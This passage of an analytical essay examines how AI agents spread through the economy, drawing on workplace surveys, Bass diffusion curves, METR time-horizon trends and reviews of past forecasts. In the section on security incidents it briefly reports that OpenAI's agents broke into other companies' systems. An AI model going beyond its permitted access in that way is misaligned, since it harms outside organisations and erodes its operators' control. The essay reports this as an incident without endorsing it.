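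Workers vary widely around that average. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. The 9 per cent of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved, while 55 per cent of workers used AI less than once a month.

Profits have changed least. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and 37 per cent attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Yet 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI regularly, far above the Census figure, partly because more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue.

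The share of organisations with any effect on profit has stayed at 37 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of disappointment than it looks. The share would not change if the effect doubled at every organisation already counted. Competition can also force firms to pass the gains on to customers. If every accounting firm halves the time it needs for a tax return and cuts its fees to match, use has spread and the work is cheaper, but the firms' profits may not rise.

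### The spread of agents

Most of these surveys cover AI in general, so a company that answers "yes" may be using a chatbot to draft emails. McKinsey also asked about agents, which it defined as systems capable of "autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Among large organisations, 40 per cent had moved beyond trials and were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent in 2025. Among organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

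Agents have spread furthest in programming, but even there, different measures give different results. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) asked a group that included students and academics a broader question, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for a file of instructions to coding agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits (saved changes to a program) that bear an agent's name.

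| Measure | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional developers who use coding agents at least weekly | May–July 2026 | 90% |
| Professional developers who use them daily | May–July 2026 | 68% |
| Stack Overflow respondents who use agents at work daily | April 2026 | 37% |
| Popular GitHub projects with instructions for agents | October 2026 | 26% |
| Commits credited to AI in tracked open-source projects | March 2026 | 6.7% |

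The share in the bottom row is small, but it had quadrupled in three months, from 1.6 per cent in December 2025. It is also an undercount, since many tools leave no mark on the changes they make. Daily use among Stack Overflow's respondents rose from 14 per cent in its 2025 survey. Most developers had tried agents before agents did much of the recorded work, so the number of users levels off while the amount of work is still rising steeply.

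### When an obstacle becomes a balancing loop

A fixed obstacle, such as a one-off security check, delays adoption without forming a loop. An obstacle forms a balancing loop if it grows as people use agents more. The formula is the same as for a reinforcing loop, but the strength is negative. Suppose 10 per cent more agent work lengthens the wait for human review so much that people cut their use by 5 per cent. The loop's strength is then −0.5, and an initial rise of 10 per cent shrinks to 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7 per cent.

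**Reliability.** An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

These figures assume that every mistake ruins the job and that mistakes occur at random. But agents fix some of their own errors. An agent that goes wrong in 5 per cent of steps but fixes four fifths of those errors performs like the 99 per cent agent in the table. Failures also cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, so a user who learns to recognise the tasks an agent will fail can avoid assigning them to it.

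As agents become more reliable, people give them longer jobs. Users who see an agent finish 82 per cent of its twenty-step jobs start to give it hundred-step jobs, of which it finishes 37 per cent. Some then go back to doing the long jobs by hand.

**Review.** Suppose a team writes 30 software changes a day and can review 40. With agents, it writes 80. It can still accept only 40, so its output rises by a third while the backlog of unreviewed changes grows by 40 a day. To limit the backlog, the team can use agents less, review less carefully or let other agents do some of the reviewing. Stack Overflow found that people still monitor most agents at work. Checking also continues after a project accepts the code, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examines who makes the later repairs.

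Automated review is growing from a small base. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* counted 297 commits by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, in data up to October 2025, and 34,940 in the next batch. Automated review shortens the review queue only if the reviewer catches errors missed by the agent that wrote the code, and two agents built on similar models may miss the same errors.

**Liability.** A company is generally liable for what its software tells customers. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An agent that can issue refunds or sign orders exposes its owner to larger claims.

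The exposure grows with adoption because many firms use the same few models. Unlike a clerk's misunderstanding, which affects that clerk's customers, a flaw in a model can affect every firm that relies on it in the same week. Insurers find such losses hard to cover, so they could demand more human approvals as use grows. It is also harder to establish whose agent caused the damage when several companies' agents share a job. Klein and Wieczorek expect that work would move back into large, integrated firms if liability became concentrated.

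**Reorganising work.** In McKinsey's survey, 6 per cent of respondents attributed at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and described AI's value as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The group has only 92 members, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit, so the comparison does not prove that redesigning workflows raises profit.

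Most workplaces have changed much less. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14 per cent of employees at organisations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration. Redesigning work takes up managers' and experienced staff's time, and each new agent project needs the same people. But once a company has finished the redesign, the next agent is easier to fit in, so this constraint can weaken over time.

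**Running costs.** One in five McKinsey respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their organisation's use of it. The most successful users reported such limits on coding agents about three times as often as everyone else. Their heavy use leads to these limits, since a team that gives agents more work uses up its budget sooner. Most respondents still expected to increase AI spending in the next year.

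**Security incidents and regulation** both follow from the use of agents, after a delay. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI paused model training. An ordinary firm would more likely cut its agents' access to files and payment systems, which would make them safer but less useful. The same incidents can also push other firms to buy agents for defence. A rule that requires human approval slows adoption, but one that settles who pays for an agent's mistakes may encourage cautious firms to start using agents.

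### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that people and institutions largely set. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as a better way to train a model. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's spread through the economy, together with the changes in jobs, training and rules that make it productive. A laboratory can improve a method in weeks, but a hospital that wants an agent to handle referrals has to test it, retrain staff and agree on who is responsible. Faster invention therefore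 leaves more abilities waiting to be used.

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. At first, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. Electricity supplied 9 per cent of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53 per cent in 1929, according to figures collected by the think tank EIG. Industrial robots spread even more slowly. The first started work in 1961, and sixty years later only 12 per cent of American manufacturing plants used any.

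Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against reading much into the number of people who have tried AI. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The later figure of 6.3 per cent is at least 1.8 times as high, after less than two years. That is fast growth, but almost 94 per cent of working hours still don't involve generative AI.

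Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* finds that what AI can do in a job does not reliably predict whether workers adopt it. People with similar tasks and access to the same products still use AI very differently, which fits the normal-technology view.

### Is software different?

Agents can spread faster than electricity did because they need no new wiring. A firm that already has computers and an internet connection can start using an agent the same day, and a better model reaches every customer at once. In programming, AI's recorded share of commits quadrupled in a single winter, while electricity took twenty years to grow sixfold in factories. But the share of smaller organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey did not rise in a year, even though they can buy the same agents over the same internet, so lack of access cannot be what held them back.

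Programming is also unusually well prepared for agents. Developers already store their work as text, keep every earlier version and run automatic tests, so an agent's mistakes are easy to find and undo. Few of these conditions hold in a warehouse or a law firm. Within programming, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found adoption more than twice as high in new projects as in an earlier sample of GitHub projects. Founders of new projects may be keener on agents, but the pattern resembles that of the factories, where a new building could be designed around electric motors and an old one had to be rebuilt.

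Agents can also do some of the work of connecting themselves to a company's existing systems. Older programs for linking these systems relied on rigid data formats and broke when any one system changed. Klein and Wieczorek argue that agents can translate between formats, write the connecting code and repair it after a change. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had chosen not to buy some software because it could build the same function with coding agents, which shows that agents already do this kind of work.

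In Klein and Wieczorek's model, when agents make integration cheaper, checking their work becomes the deciding expense. An agent may connect a hospital's booking system to its billing system in an afternoon, but someone still has to confirm that the right patients are billed. Smaller firms seldom have large software teams, so they should have gained most if agents had removed most of the cost of integration. But by mid-2026 they had fallen further behind large firms.

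A third reply is that diffusion is slow but that this doesn't matter for AI research. A handful of companies can use agents to build better models even if no hospital or law firm adopts them. Many of the usual frictions are also weaker at these companies, because the staff who check an agent's code know the system well, failed experiments harm no outside customers, and managers can reorganise a research team quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is better evidence for this reply than any survey of businesses could be. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, so the effect was not universal.

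Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages allow for this, since invention can speed up while diffusion stays slow. But the Anthropic result undermines the inference from low adoption to slow progress. Adoption in a business survey could stay at 25 per cent while the models inside AI companies improved faster every quarter. Those companies face friction too, as Anthropic's review bottleneck and OpenAI's pause in training show.

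### Which loops need wide adoption

The six loops depend on diffusion to very different degrees.

| Loop | Can run within a few companies | Needs wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Agents help to build the next model | – |
| Prices | Agents write faster software for running models | Many customers share the fixed costs |
| Revenue and data | A few heavy users pay large bills | Sales keep pace with spending on chips |
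| Rivalry | AI developers react to each other | Ordinary firms copy their competitors |
| Copying | Developers distil or download models | Many builders write shared tools |
| Agents dealing with agents | One firm's agents delegate to each other | Customers and suppliers use agents too |

The research loop still depends indirectly on customers, who help pay for its chips. But revenue depends on how heavily people use agents as well as how many people use them. Ten million people who each pay $20 a month bring in $2.4 billion a year, and so do 100,000 developers if their employers spend $2,000 a month on agents for each of them. Concentrated use of the kind Lazer and colleagues found can therefore finance a lot of research even while most workers hardly use AI.

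Agents that deal with other agents need the widest adoption, though not necessarily across the whole economy. If most freight companies and their customers had agents, a haulier without one could lose orders even if few schools or restaurants used any. At the same national adoption rate of 25 per cent, the network effect would be much stronger if a quarter of industries, weighted by their number of firms, had adopted agents completely than if every industry were at 25 per cent.

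## Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves as forecasts of adoption

In late 2025, 17 per cent of American businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau's reworded survey, and a year later 25 per cent did. If adoption keeps rising by 8 percentage points a year, it will reach 57 per cent at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach 117 per cent, which is impossible. The two forecasts use the same data and differ only in their assumptions about why businesses adopt AI.

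### What each curve assumes

A straight line assumes that the same number of adopters join every year, however many there already are. This would fit adoption through an agency whose fixed staff can connect 500 firms a year to agents. An exponential assumes constant percentage growth, which happens when each adopter brings in others and nothing limits growth. An S-curve starts like an exponential but slows as it approaches a ceiling, because fewer potential adopters are left.

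The phrase "straight line" is ambiguous because charts use two kinds of scale. On an ordinary scale, a straight line means that adoption grows by the same amount each year. On a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as from 20 to 40, it means that adoption grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. Suppose adoption rises from 10 to 12 per cent in the first year. Ten years after the start, a straight line on an ordinary scale gives 30 per cent, and one on a logarithmic scale gives 62 per cent.

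A logarithmic chart can also hide changes in the growth rate. The combined revenue of leading AI companies looks like a nearly straight line on Todd's chart, although its yearly growth rate more than doubled between 2024 and early 2026.

An exponential forecast of a share must eventually fail, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. The length of tasks that agents can complete has no such limit, and neither does the amount of work each user gives them. Use can therefore keep growing exponentially after nearly everyone has adopted agents, as may be happening among software developers.

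### The Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published the best-known model of S-shaped adoption in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have adopted a product, and dF/dt is how fast that share grows. The number p measures adoption that does not depend on other users, such as a purchase after seeing an advertisement. The number q measures how strongly existing users lead others to adopt, for example through word of mouth or competition. The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have not adopted yet.

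Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. At first, adoption grows at 1 percentage point a year. When half of the eventual users have adopted, it grows at (0.01 + 0.25) × 0.5, or 13 points a year. The table compares the model with two forecasts that someone could make after year 3.

| Year | Bass model | Line through years 1 and 3 | Exponential through years 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
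| 3 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 19% | 12% | 34% |
| 8 | 53% | 20% | about 400% |
| 12 | 90% | 31% | over 10,000% |

A straight line does much better in the middle of the curve, where growth is nearly constant. A line through years 5 and 8 predicts 76 per cent for year 10, the same as the model, but it predicts 99 per cent for year 12, when the model gives 90.

Fitting an S-curve instead of a line does not solve the problem, because the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. In the next table, the second product can reach at most half of the population, but at the start its potential users adopt it on their own at twice the rate of the first product's.

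| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100%, p = 0.01 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 19% | 53% | 90% |
| Ceiling 50%, p = 0.02 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 16% | 35% | 48% |

No survey could reliably tell these products apart after three years, yet one eventually reaches almost twice as many people as the other.

### How feedback changes the curve

The Bass model contains one reinforcing loop, in which users bring in more users. It assumes that the product stays the same and that p, q and the ceiling are constant. The feedback loops around AI agents can change all three parameters.

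A more reliable agent raises p, because more people find it useful whatever others do. Competition between firms and dealings between agents raise q, because each new user gives its competitors and trading partners a stronger reason to adopt. Lower prices and better models can raise the ceiling by making agents worthwhile for firms that had no use for them. Balancing loops lower these values. For example, early users whose review queues grow may recommend agents less warmly, which lowers q.

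Suppose a forecaster fits the first curve in year 5, when adoption is 19 per cent, and predicts 53 per cent for year 8. If cheap open models then raise q from 0.5 to 0.8, adoption in year 8 is 73 per cent. If security incidents instead lower q to 0.3, it is 39 per cent. In both cases the curve fitted the data up to year 5 perfectly, but the forecast was wrong because q changed afterwards.

### Fitting the business survey

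The Census figures fit any of these curves because they include only two comparable readings, a year apart. The next table extends four of the curves. Both S-curves use the simplest form, in which p is zero.

| End of year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33% | 41% | 57% |
| Exponential | 37% | 54% | 117% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 35% | 47% | 70% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | 32% | 36% | 39% |

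The four forecasts for 2027 are within 5 percentage points of one another, so a straight line is good enough for a year ahead. For 2030, even the two S-curve forecasts are 31 points apart. More data would narrow this gap only if the causes of adoption stayed the same.

Businesses in the survey underestimated adoption over the past six months by 2.3 percentage points. This error is small relative to the total adoption rate, but it is more than half of the roughly 4 points by which adoption normally grows in six months. The businesses now expect adoption to reach 28.2 per cent by mid-2027, close to the 29 per cent that a straight line gives.

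An exponential forecast fails much sooner when growth is fast. The share of commits credited to AI in tracked open-source projects rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026. Had it kept growing exponentially at that rate, it would have reached 28 per cent in June and 118 per cent in September, which is impossible. A straight line through the same points gives 17 per cent in September, which is possible. But some of the increase may reflect tools that had begun to label their changes, and choosing a different curve would not correct for that.

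### From seven months to less than four

METR's time horizon has the longest record of any measure of agents' abilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 could complete tasks that took people about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that took them about 110 minutes. This put o3 above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress had recently sped up.

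In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, covered only models released since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues published the latest estimate in a November 2026 update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the update's doubling time as 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

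| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Since 2024 | about 3.5 months |
| November 2026 update | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months |

The estimated doubling time fell mostly because later estimates left out older models. Estimates for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 5.4 months instead of 4.3.

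The table below starts from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and extends three trends to November 2026.

| Trend | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from GPT-2 to o3 | 2.3 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (4.3 months) | 40 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the ordinary straight line was too low by a factor of 17 and the original exponential by a factor of 3. The 131-day trend was about right, but it had an advantage because METR calculated it partly from models released after o3. METR has also changed its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough.

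METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in finite time. It rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, small differences between early points can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, as with the two Bass curves.

### Would slower chip growth bend the trend?

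An exponential trend continues only as long as its causes do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the main cause is compute. In their model, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same percentage rate, the result is simple:

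growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14. The researchers checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. Horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, though the gains tapered off slightly for the largest models.

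OpenAI's spending plans implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues projected that, with this slowdown, agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. Agents would reach an 80 per cent success rate on such tasks seven years later than the trend suggested.

The 2033 date now looks much too late. A working month is 167 hours, about two doublings from the 40 hours that agents reached in November 2026. Two doublings would take seven or eight months at the current rate, and about 14 even at the old rate. Agents would take until 2033 only if the doubling time lengthened to about three years. Kwa and colleagues' forecast of month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031 also looks late.

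The model left out two possible causes of faster growth. It assumed that the search for better algorithms is limited by compute rather than by researchers, so AI researchers could not start a self-sustaining acceleration. It also treated the relation between compute and horizons as fixed. *METR Time Horizons* points out that both had grown three- to fourfold a year until horizon growth rose to about tenfold, without a matching increase in compute costs. The essay attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which was using a growing share of training compute. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that share could not grow much further. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but 2027 will be a better test.

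### Tasks that take weeks

The estimates for recent models are less certain than those for earlier ones. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old limit of 30 hours. Few people will spend several weeks on a test task, so the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured.

Small choices in the analysis also affect estimates more for strong models. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the estimated horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent.

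*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results while allowing for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of one 40-hour working week could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, but the public data are not detailed enough to check this.

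Some doublings of task length are also harder for AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside this range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This could explain some of the rapid growth while models were passing through the easy range, but not the growth since then.

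For tasks longer than a few weeks, the measure may stop making sense. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) observes that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one simple bug, but they can divide up a month-long project fairly well. Many year-long projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might then be able to run projects of any size by dividing them among other agents. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because the people on a project need a sense of the whole, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. One of her colleagues suggests measuring how long a team would need instead of how long one person would.

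The success rate matters even more for adoption. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, horizons at an 80 per cent success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50 per cent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, with a fourfold gap and horizons doubling every seven months, agents would succeed at a task 80 per cent of the time 14 months after they first succeeded half of the time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the wait would be about seven months. But the gap may have widened. Todd puts the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14 hours for 50 per cent and one hour for 80 per cent, a difference of almost four doublings. An employer who needs reliable work could therefore see much less progress than the 50 per cent horizon suggests.

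### Benchmarks and real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on the tasks that agents complete inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the 80 per cent horizons implied by the index are 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the companies' data suggest about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

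Some of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR tested agents on its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents performed as one would expect from the contractors' times. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own staff would need, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The comparison also depends on converting index scores into horizons, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

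Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. A constant difference in how people measure time cannot explain the slower growth. Four months is a short period, and users may have given agents harder tasks as the models improved. Still, OpenAI's measure is more relevant to a forecast of adoption than METR's benchmark because it is based on real work.

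### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how one surprising result can lead a forecaster to revise too much. In January, she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. November's figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The year isn't over, but the January range, which was based on the long-run trend, has so far been more accurate than the March guess.

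The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the one before. Todd gives the usual argument that an agent that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for several weeks of work should also manage several months. One of his readers objected that being able to complete a two-week job doesn't make a junior programmer ready to lead a project with a million lines of code.

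The scenario was too optimistic about benchmarks in its first year. A discussion in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared the scenario with GPT-5's results in August 2025. The best score on a standard programming test was about 75 per cent, compared with 85 per cent in the scenario. GPT-5's 80 per cent time horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached 4 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had a time horizon of only about one hour.

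Yet AI has sped up research earlier than *AI 2027* expected. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the scenario. *METR Time Horizons* also expected this speedup later. It forecast that AI would double the pace of research once models had time horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028, but Anthropic's pace doubled when horizons were about a week. These forecasts seem to have gone wrong mainly in how they linked benchmark results to research speed.

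The most carefully defined forecast of acceleration has not yet been resolved. It concerns effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting, whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had tripled every year in the earlier period, it would have to grow 27-fold for each of the two years. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

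When asked to suppose that AI beat people at open-ended, month-long research projects, the two groups raised their median probabilities to 20.5 and 18 per cent, which removed most of the disagreement. They still disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave a median probability above 18 per cent to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. The groups were small, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

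Recent data suggest that these probabilities were too low. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became about twice as fast in early 2024. METR found that progress had since sped up by another factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, or 1.4 for models from all developers. Together, these factors make progress 2.8 to 3.8 times as fast as before 2024. If index points track percentage growth in effective compute, this is close to the threshold. But the faster pace would have to last two years, and Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Under the question's rules, a panel of experts must also judge the growth in effective compute, and they might not accept the index as a substitute.

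### Forecasting with loops

A forecaster first needs to choose one quantity to predict, because the share of firms that use agents, the amount of work each firm gives them and the length of tasks they can complete all grow at different rates. The forecaster can then fit a straight line, an exponential and an S-curve to all but the latest year of data and check which best predicts that year. These curves are a starting point, and the forecaster can then consider which feedback loops could change them before the forecast date.

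The loops act after very different delays, so most of them cannot affect a short forecast.

| Loop | Approximate delay | Evidence for a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Months, to develop and test a new model | Models improve faster although staff and chips do not grow faster |
| Prices | Weeks to months, because savings mostly arrive with new models | Customers with randomly assigned discounts give agents many more jobs |
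| Revenue and data | Hours to retrain on users' reactions, up to six years for new power lines | Revenue grows faster than spending on compute |
| Rivalry | Days for a security fix, months for a new model | Firms buy agents soon after a competitor does |
| Copying | Three to ten months | Open models catch up on private tests |
| Agents dealing with agents | Unknown | Firms adopt sooner when their trading partners have agents |

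Delays also add up. In November 2026, agents could complete week-long software tasks about half of the time. At the current pace, they would reach an 80 per cent success rate in mid-2027 if the gap between the task lengths they manage at the two success rates is fourfold, or around the end of 2027 if it is as wide as for Claude Opus 4.6. A firm that waits for an open model of the same quality might wait another three to ten months. If it then needs six months to test the agent and change its procedures, the new ability would affect its work between spring 2028 and spring 2029. A faster research loop today should therefore hardly change a forecast of ordinary firms' adoption in 2027, but it could greatly change a forecast for 2029.

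New evidence about a loop is easier to use if the forecaster divides the loop into links. Davidson (2026) did this for AI research in *Updates from METR report*, written after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The first link runs from more capable models to more research labour, the second from labour to total research effort, and the third from effort back to more capable models. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large gain in labour. His estimate of the second changed little, since a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. He considers the third somewhat stronger, because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier. He therefore made a larger change to his forecast of when AI might fully automate AI research, which is now earlier, than to his probability of an intelligence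 explosion afterwards, which is now higher.

A forecast range should reflect past errors as well as the spread between curves. For the share of businesses that use AI at the end of 2027, the four curves give 32 to 37 per cent. Businesses' own forecast was off by 2.3 points over six months. An error of that size in each half of the year would widen the range to about 27 to 42 per cent. A change in the survey's wording could push the result outside even this range, as it did in 2025.

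Forecasters do best to write down in advance what would change their forecast. In spring 2026, Todd listed five signs of an acceleration to watch over the next three months. Since then, better evidence on research uplift, faster growth on Anthropic's index and higher prices for renting chips have pointed towards an acceleration, while slower growth in Anthropic's revenue has pointed the other way. The fifth sign was the time horizon of Claude Mythos at an 80 per cent success rate, which Todd expected to be about six hours.

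All four curves predict a Census survey result between 28 and 31 per cent in mid-2027, so a reading then could not show which curve is right. But a result below 26 or above 33 per cent would not fit any of them, and the forecaster should then find out which loop has changed before fitting a new curve.
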